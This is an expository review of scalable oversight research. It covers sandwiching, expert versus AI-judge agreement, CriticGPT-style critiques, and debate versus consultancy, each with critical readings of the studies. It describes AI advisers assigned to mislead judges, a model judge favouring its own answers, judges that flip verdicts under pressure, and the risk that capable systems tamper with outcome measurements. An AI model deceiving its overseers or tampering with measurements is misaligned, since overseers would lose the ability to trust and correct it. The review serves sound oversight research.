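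### Other kinds of non-expert

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow because researchers have to design and pilot a technique that people can follow, and each person may need tens of minutes for one hard question. Artificial sandwiching replaces the non-experts with a weaker AI model, so researchers can test a new technique in hours. They can also use more tasks, including many that people would find easy, as long as the weaker model can't do them alone.

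In this version, if the weaker and stronger models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by copying the stronger one's answer, which would produce a good score without any oversight. Researchers therefore need to give the stronger model some reason or tendency to be wrong. In a debate, they can assign it the wrong answer to defend. In chess, they could let a weak program consult a strong one that sometimes recommends a bad move. Random bad moves would test whether the weak program can cope with noise, but moves that look sound to a weak player and slowly lose the game would better test whether it can cope with a misleading adviser.

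A weaker model standing in for people may not make the same mistakes they do. It doesn't get tired, and it may share blind spots with a stronger model trained on similar text. Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments also put a small model in the human role, but the small model supplies training labels and doesn't question the stronger one.

Researchers can also turn capable people into non-experts by withholding time or information, as the five-minute limit did on QuALITY. *Automation collapse*, an essay on letting AI systems carry out safety research, mentions a version based on context. One group with extra context checks a set of answers, another group gives a model feedback without that context, and researchers see whether the model still arrives at the checked answers. The same kind of person can fill both roles, so nobody has to find rare specialists. However, people who lack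 only time or a document can still recognise a good argument, but people who lack medical training may not be able to. Success with restricted people therefore doesn't show how well the technique would work for people who lack the expertise itself.

### Non-experts who specify software

A person who asks an AI system to build a website may be unable to judge the code and may struggle to say what the website should do. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used sandwiching to study the second problem in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system asks the user questions before work begins, then writes a product requirements document, which lists what the software must do. They scored this document because it is easier to assess than a finished program, where a bug can be mistaken for a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

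The system starts from a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, and divides the project into a tree of smaller topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also say that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the system summarises the answers and uses them to revise the rest of the tree. Once it has covered every topic, a model writes the document from all the answers.

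For the main test, Zhou, Xi and colleagues built 37 cases from real websites. In each case, an AI model wrote a requirements document for the existing site, which stood for what the user really wanted. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user and answered the system's questions using that document. A third model played the expert and counted how many of the original requirements the new document met.

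The comparison methods were a free conversation between the simulated user and the model, and coding agents that received only the first request. The table shows the share of requirements each method met.

| Model | Coding agent, first request only | Free conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

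The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain from 35.9% to 55.4% with Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding agent, the gain was 19% with Gemini and less than 4% with Claude.

The overall scores also don't fit well with the paper's scores for the five parts of each document. With GPT-5, the question tree beat free conversation by 17 points overall, but by no more than 13 points on any single part. That can't happen if the overall score weights the parts the same way for both methods. Simple averages of the five parts still favor the question tree, but by smaller margins of 10 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and 13 for Gemini.

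The researchers checked their stand-ins for people. Three AI judges agreed with one another 87% to 90% of the time, though they could still share mistakes, and human annotators objected to only 0.5% of the requirements used for scoring. In a test on 272 questions, two human annotators gave the same answer 72% of the time. Even on the questions where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1, which simulated the user, gave a different answer 32% of the time. The only real user in the study was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but one person's results can't show how well the method works for others.

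Zhou, Xi and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. One version based the reward only on how rarely the simulated user said they didn't care, which raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the expert judge's scores raised it to 55.9%. So the larger gain relied on expert help during training, which sandwiching is meant to avoid.

The study is good evidence that structured questions can draw out preferences a user already has. The simulated user had a finished document to answer from, though, while a real client may not have decided what they want. The paper's claim that its system lets non-experts produce documents of expert quality has weaker support, because no expert used the system for comparison and even the best documents missed a third of the requirements. The study also doesn't measure how often non-experts approve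 faulty work, because the users never judged the final document.

The scores can't be compared with the 50% and 72% that Bowman and colleagues' participants recovered, because the scores have no expert ceiling and measure something else. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues more broadly that experiments designed for one oversight technique, especially debate, don't carry over to others, and it proposes a common test.

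### When models pass the experts

Sandwiching becomes less informative even before a model outperforms the experts. If experts score 90% on a task and the model scores 89%, non-experts can reach 89% by copying all its answers. Good oversight can then add at most one point, and a test of 100 questions can't detect a difference that small.

Once the model outscores experts, the formula for the share of the gap recovered is misleading. Suppose the model scores 94% alone, non-experts using it score 92%, and experts score 90%. With the model as the baseline, the share recovered is (92 − 94) / (90 − 94) = 0.5. The non-experts made the model's answers worse, but they appear to have closed half the gap.

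Scoring can also fail when the experts' verdict is the ground truth, because a correct answer they don't understand counts as an error and a subtle error they miss counts as a success. If assisted non-experts disagree with the experts, either side could be right. A test with a reliable answer key avoids this problem, so researchers can keep using it to measure accuracy after models have overtaken the experts. But they can no longer score new work that only experts could judge.

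Cotra suggested ways to continue past this point, using the example of a model that picks shares better than any professional. Researchers could give professional analysts and ordinary people the same AI assistance, have each group train a model, and check whether the two models behave alike. If they do, the assistance may have made up for the missing expertise, although it could also have led both groups into the same errors. Researchers could also compare these models with one trained on which shares actually rose over the following year. Cotra thought training on outcomes was useful for research but risky as a long-term way to train very capable systems, because they might learn to tamper with the measurements.

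She also argued that if a technique works for people at several levels of ability, and in several fields, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is plausible for a small step, provided that the technique never relied on expert knowledge and the model doesn't start making a new kind of error. To support her argument, researchers would have to test one technique across capability gaps of many sizes. Bowman and colleagues tested one model with one small group of people per task, so their results can't show whether oversight gets worse as the gap grows.

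## What expert, non-expert and AI judges can tell apart

Sandwiching experiments rely on experts being able to judge work that non-experts can't. The experts' advantage may come from knowledge, time or access to sources, and studies often change all three at once. Bowman and colleagues compared hurried readers with people who had no time limit, and Wen and colleagues scored hurried students against tests that others had written at leisure. We can't tell from comparisons like these how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

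Good sources can partly replace a judge's own knowledge. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested AI answers to legal questions. Two of its authors rated answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them, and their verdicts matched closely. According to the paper, the documents made specialised legal expertise unnecessary.

### GPQA

GPQA, a set of science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, provides the clearest early measurement of how much specialist knowledge alone helps. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, which other specialists in the same field and skilled people from outside it then tried to answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right. The outsiders got 34%, although they could search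 the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

On GPQA, experts scored forty points above chance and non-experts scored nine. The non-experts had plenty of time and sources, so a lack of either can't explain their low score. GPQA used questions chosen because a web search wouldn't answer them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. It also asked people to find answers, which is usually harder than checking an answer that an AI has already explained.

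The experts scored 65%. Discounting mistakes they later recognised raises this to 74%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). These mistakes accounted for about a quarter of their disagreements with the question writers. The best model scored 39% in late 2023, and frontier models passed the experts within roughly a year.

Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. In the launch table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, that model scores 96.0% and five other recent models score between 92.6% and 95.3%. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is about seven questions. Vals AI, which runs its own tests, had a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard that month, and has stopped testing new models on it because scores have levelled off near the top. These results aren't directly comparable with the experts'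 65%, which covers all the questions Rein and colleagues collected. The subset keeps only questions that experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

The models' lead is still large enough to weaken an expert's verdict as evidence that a model is wrong. If an expert who gets 75% of such questions right disagrees with a model that gets 95% right, the expert is probably wrong.

### How far experts agree with one another

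Researchers who score evaluators against experts need to know how consistent the experts are. The simplest measure is how often two experts give the same verdict, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 84. If each had approved 90% at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, which is close to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which some studies use instead, makes a similar correction and is interpreted the same way.

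Disagreement between experts limits how often any judge can match their verdicts. Suppose every item has one right verdict, and each expert finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, and pairs of experts agreed 58% of the time. Under these assumptions, each expert was right about 70% of the time, so even a judge who was always right would match an individual expert on only about 70% of verdicts.

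The AI judge in that study agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the paper concludes that it may track the experts' consensus better than a typical expert does. But the study used ten pairs, so the margin of error on that 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The same calculation gives a range of about 60% to 100% for the judge's true accuracy.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The frontier models they tested, including those from different companies, shared even more of their errors.

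Experts may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that on subjective questions this disagreement is part of what researchers should study. In that case there is no single right verdict, and the calculation above doesn't apply.

### Physicians and AI judges

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, during one week in June 2026. For questions in their own specialty, 149 practising US physicians compared answers from two of four systems: OpenEvidence and the general models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness without knowing which system had written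 which answer. They made 1,156 comparisons in total.

In the main analysis, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 25 points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's loss rate was 21 points higher than its win rate.

When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their ratings fell within one step of each other on a five-step scale about 75% of the time, which is easy to do by chance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on ease of verification. The higher figures, which Feng and colleagues call "moderate to high", mean that the physicians disagreed only 23% to 38% less than they would have by chance. One reason may be that they worked quickly. The median comparison took 127 seconds, enough to read two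 short answers but hardly enough to look anything up.

The researchers then had the three general models judge the same pairs. The models mostly ranked the same system first as the physicians did, but ordered the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. So Gemini ordered about 73% of the pairs of systems as the physicians did, and GPT-5.5 only 40%, less than the 50% expected from a random ranking. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. Combining the three models didn't help, since their joint ranking had a tau of −0.07.

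This is a good reason not to let a model judge a contest it is competing in. It is weaker evidence that the physicians were right, because nobody established which answers were correct. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or hurried physicians may have mistaken length for accuracy. Some of the AI judges' disagreement also concerns systems the physicians couldn't tell apart. The physicians found Gemini more accurate than Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude more accurate in 26.4%, and called the rest about equal.

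OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the questions. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test. Feng and colleagues mention another study in which general models did better than specialised tools on several criteria. That study used 12 graders and questions from a company's ChatGPT system. These problems cast more doubt on OpenEvidence's win than on the finding that AI judges and physicians rank systems differently.

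### Four thousand hours on executive decisions

The experts in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had far more time. The company Sovrano AI recruited 47 people with experience in European finance, marketing, business and product management. They wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Six models answered without web access or other tools. Two experts graded each answer without knowing its source. They marked it against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 for qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and ranked all the answers. Grading six answers took about five hours, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

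A model "solved" a question if its answer averaged at least 3 on the quality scores and met at least 60% of the checklist. Question writers also wrote their own ideal answers to 33 questions, and other experts graded these answers blind. The table also gives the six models' scores from an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro.

| Answers from | Questions solved | Quality score from experts | Quality score from AI judge |
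|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | – |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The gap between 92.4% and 56.9% exaggerates the experts' advantage. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what graders would look for. Their answers met 95% of the checklist items, against 62% for Fable 5, but scored only 0.19 points higher on quality. The writers had also revised each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model failed enough of the question's checklist. Graders ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time. These rankings are better evidence because graders could prefer an answer for any reason.

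Two experts ranking the same answers agreed only weakly, with a tau between 0.34 and 0.43 depending on how they expressed their judgment, so they ordered roughly 70% of pairs the same way. The AI judge agreed better with individual experts, at 0.47 to 0.51. This may be because it more consistently put the generally stronger models first, as it ranked the six models exactly as the experts did overall. A judge could do that while missing what was unusually good or bad about a particular answer. Arnal and colleagues instead treat the higher agreement as an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models. The table shows that it did exaggerate them, but this explanation is less likely because tau depends only on order, so stretching the scores can't raise it, except perhaps by breaking ties.

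### Teaching an AI judge what experts look for

If AI judges fail because their instructions leave out what experts care about, better instructions should help. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI answers about the news. Their company, Forum AI, interviewed senior experts as they evaluated answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts independently labeled answers using these standards, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the resulting labels, then tested it on new items.

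| Question about the answer | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does it cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Unlike alpha, F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the judge's F1 of 0.97 and the experts' alpha of 0.69 don't show that the judge did better than the experts. The team wanted an alpha of at least 0.67, and agreement on political lean fell just short.

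Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rules for judging sources. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The whitepaper concludes that capable models can't replace expert guidance. However, the experts counted commercial content, informal sources, state-controlled outlets and sources outside their field of competence as bad, and the agents weren't given this definition. So the experiment shows that a judge needs to know the standard, which is a useful but less surprising result. Giving the agents the written standards without examples of expert labels would have been a better test of whether they could apply those standards.

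### Do raters notice when someone swaps their choice?

Preference data for RLHF usually comes from ordinary raters rather than specialists. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well such raters track their own preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them why it was better. Psychologists call failing to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

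Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had preferred an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw a response claiming that Lucifer was itself a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

People missed 91% of the swaps, but their original choices may still have been sound, because Wu swapped the responses after they had chosen. The page showed only one response, so they had to notice the swap from memory. In 69 of the undetected cases, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and barely read the page. In 42 they defended the swapped response, and in the other 71 their reasons were too vague to classify.

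The experiment implies that developers can't count on raters to catch recording errors, and that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater considered the choice. Participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance, which is a more direct warning about preference data.

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models by flipping some labels at random. With 10% flipped, a small reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by less than one point, so a developer would probably not notice. Halving the average difference between the model's scores for preferred and rejected responses took about 16% flipped labels for the small model and about 33% for a larger one. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than flipping the 30% with the clearest differences, and raters are likely to be least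 sure about close pairs. But Wu chose these flip rates, and the experiment with people doesn't show how many real labels are wrong.

AI judges have a different weakness, which is that they often change their choice when someone argues for the other response. Wu tested 15 models this way, and the median model switched 91% of the time. Nine of the 15 almost always corrected Wu when calmly and wrongly told that they had chosen the other response.

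### Two readings of the evidence

These studies may show that experts still see things that models and automated judges miss. The best support comes from open-ended professional work, where quality depends on facts or customs that the text doesn't mention. For example, a plan for laying off German staff may look complete to someone who doesn't know that the works council has to be involved. In EuroExec, experts preferred other experts' answers to those of every model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a similar result from GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals preferred human work to the best model's in just over half of comparisons, though models have improved since then.

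An automated judge showed the same weakness on literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written reviews highest. An AI judge, Qwen, gave the human reviews an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490. Elo scores predict how often one review will beat another, and a gap that large means Qwen would almost never prefer the human review. The judge was moderately good at telling whether a review covered the expected papers, but much worse at telling whether its claims had support.

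AI judges can agree well with people on average and still reject many valid but unexpected answers. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that, on riddles from many cultures, AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.8). Yet individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Such a judge would undervalue a system that finds good solutions nobody had thought of.

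A single expert's verdict on a single answer is clearly too noisy to rank the strongest systems on clinical questions or research reports, but random noise averages out over many verdicts. In EuroExec, about 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next, although pairs of experts often disagreed. The ten strictest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same ranking, except that the strictest ten couldn't separate the top two models.

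Expert preferences are a poor way to choose between systems with similar scores, partly because separating them takes many more comparisons. To clearly distinguish Gemini's two-point lead over Claude on accuracy from chance, Feng and colleagues would have needed roughly 4,800 comparisons between those two systems, about four times as many as they made between all four. A lead half that size would require four times as many as the 4,800. Also, if most physicians mistake length for accuracy, adding more physicians will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

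Neither problem is serious when a judge can compare an answer with a good reference. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether reported security flaws matched known ones. Two security PhD students agreed with each other on all 50 sampled findings, and the judge agreed with them on 48. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had AI judges score models' proposed laws against set criteria. The judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. In these tasks, people had already done the hardest part of the evaluation by documenting the flaws or writing the criteria.

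## How critiques and debates change what a judge can catch

When nobody has documented an answer's flaws, a judge can ask an AI model to look for them. Researchers have studied three kinds of help. In a critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask questions. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments.

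Suppose a judge has to decide whether the captain in a long story turned his ship around because the fuel was running low or because he was afraid of what the crew would discover. The second answer is correct, but the judge hasn't read the story.

If a model answers "low fuel", a critic might object that the tanks were full two pages earlier, and the judge only has to check that passage. A consultant defending "low fuel" might show the judge a genuine quotation in which the captain tells the crew that the fuel won't last. The judge can ask whether anything in the story contradicts this, but the consultant has an incentive to say no. In a debate, the opposing adviser would quote the passage about the full tanks, and the judge could work out from the two quotations that the captain was lying.

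### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques on short summaries that answered a question about a text. For each summary, one paid labeller looked for flaws alone, and another also saw eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead readers. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques, a gain of 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14.

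The critiques also led to more mistaken complaints. The people who planted the flaws considered 73% of the unaided labellers' complaints valid, and 71% of the aided labellers'. But aided labellers complained more often, so valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers found fault with 54% of model-written summaries when working alone and 78% when given critiques. The study had no ground truth for these summaries, so we can't tell how many of the extra objections were valid.

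In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers then used RLHF to train the critic to write critiques like those the contractors ranked highly.

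McAleese and colleagues compared the critic model's critiques with those of contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The second figure may understate the model's advantage, because this set contained only bugs that a contractor had already caught. They think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

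CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critics that made more claims found more real bugs and more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which were more complete but contained more false or trivial complaints.

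In another condition, contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, with fewer false and trivial complaints than the critic alone. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so a bug that the critic missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Critiques probably account for some of the difference, but the critic had picked out answers that looked suspicious, and some contractors may have believed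 false complaints. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to contractors with and without critiques and compare their verdicts with ground truth.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A critic can only report flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect more flaws than they could explain. A model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, they had the model criticise both, asked people which criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and took the summary with the less serious flaw.

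Selecting summaries by the model's own ratings gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, so the ratings contained information about quality that people didn't get from the critiques. The difference was about the same for small and large models. The same difference appeared on logic puzzles, but on addition problems and reading tests the critiques worked better than the ratings.

The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the models detected particular flaws but failed to report them. A model might rate a summary as poor because its style resembles a careless writer's. Developers could show judges the rating alone, but the judges would have to trust it.

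*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise a flawed solution and identify the error, using harder material than earlier tests. Its five datasets contain long solutions whose reasoning experts had checked. They cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but much worse at identifying the error. Luck explains part of this, since a yes-or-no verdict is much easier to guess than a specific error.

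Recchia and colleagues also tested experts, in one case on medical questions chosen mainly because an earlier GPT-4 model got them wrong. A single clinician approved 92% of the model's correct solutions and 56% of its wrong ones. On flawed solutions, the clinician's account of the error matched the reference account only 34% of the time. Clinicians on this dataset could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, so haste and a lack of sources are unlikely explanations.

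Programmers who reviewed arguments about whether a program worked could tell with 92% accuracy whether an argument had reached the right verdict. But when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, their account of its mistake matched the reference only 26% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be different descriptions of the same problem, or different problems in the same argument.

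A critic can likewise be right that a program is broken but wrong about why. A judge who then rejects the program counts as catching the error without understanding it or being able to fix it. Experiments on critiques should therefore check the judge's reasons as well as the verdict. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets make this possible, but Recchia and colleagues used them to test unassisted models and experts, so their results don't show whether critiques or debates would help.

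### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because the opponent will expose a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with people as both debaters and judges. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a long science fiction story from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. The judge saw only a question and two answers, one right and one wrong but tempting. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story.

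The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Participants competed for the best average score, which for judges was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who raised the right answer's probability from 80% to 90% gained about 0.17 points, enough to offset the points deducted for three more rounds. Because the scoring was logarithmic, judges lost more points for confident mistakes, so they did best by reporting the probabilities they believed.

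Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers started collecting consultancies four months after debates. Judges had more practice by then, which would, if anything, have made consultancy look better.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. This suggests that more skilled advisers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The researchers found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, which would make sense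 if GPT-4 was not yet very good at arguing or deceiving.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of the advisers' skill. AI advisers argued for three rounds about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't see, and a program marked which quotations came from the text. To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince a judge.

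| Judges and advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, 2023 | – | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI models, 2024 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model judging AI models, 2024 | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues rated debaters by their wins and losses and found that more persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent. A consultant faces no opponent, so persuasiveness helped it more when it was defending the wrong answer, and more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate.

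With human judges, debate closed most of the gap to expert performance. Readers with access to the story score at least 89% on such questions. If the ceiling were 89%, debate would have recovered (88 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 0.97 of the gap. Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher, because they kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. If it were 100%, debate would have recovered 0.70 and consultancy 0.45. The researchers also selected the human judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations.

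Both studies compare debate with a version of consultancy in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case. An assistant that chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time would give a trusting judge 90% accuracy, more than either study's debates achieved. Debate's ten-point lead is therefore over a consultant that may be trying to mislead, and its lead over an ordinary assistant could be smaller or negative.

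### Missing information and missing skill

These judges lacked only the text, as in the sandwiching test on QuALITY, so one verified quotation could supply the missing fact. In advanced chemistry, a judge may have all the information and still be unable to check a calculation. In that case, the judge has no way to choose between two confident explanations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study's results also show that debate can do worse than letting the judge answer alone when the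 advisers have no text that is hidden from the judge.

Debate improves a judge's accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes, so its effect depends on how well the judge does alone. A judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any true quotation will help. A judge who can solve 80% of a set of logic problems alone has many more correct answers to lose, because in a debate they hear a skilled case for the wrong answer on every problem, including the ones they would have got right.

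Recchia and colleagues describe another difficulty with judgments that depend on intuition. A model arguing about which word is most likely to come next in a document might recognise the right word from thousands of patterns that it can't explain, while another word could be easier to defend. A debate might then favour the better-argued answer over the more accurate one. Saunders and colleagues found the same gap between detecting and explaining in their critics.

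Researchers have also tested debate with human judges on questions that aren't about fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate and consultancy on disputed factual claims with five kinds of judge, one of them human. All five were more accurate with debate. The most accurate judges were AI models given the personas of human judges, which reached 78.5% with debate when the debaters knew the persona. As in Kenton's experiments, the lead over consultancy doesn't measure how much better the judges did than they would have without an adviser.

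### Confidence and arguments on both sides

The main objection to all these methods is that help may increase judges' confidence more than their accuracy. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants became overconfident on exam questions when they used an assistant. A good explanation could have the same effect, because people may take their feeling of understanding as evidence that the answer is right.

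Palod and colleagues, whose figures for one-sided explanations appeared earlier, also tested a possible remedy by showing one group the AI's answer with arguments for and against it. This is like a short debate in which neither side can reply. Others saw the model's full reasoning or a summary of it. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

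| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |

People who saw arguments for both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But people who saw the full reasoning separated right from wrong answers equally well, and those who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that showing both sides was the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups were so small that even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided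 arguments could be due to chance.

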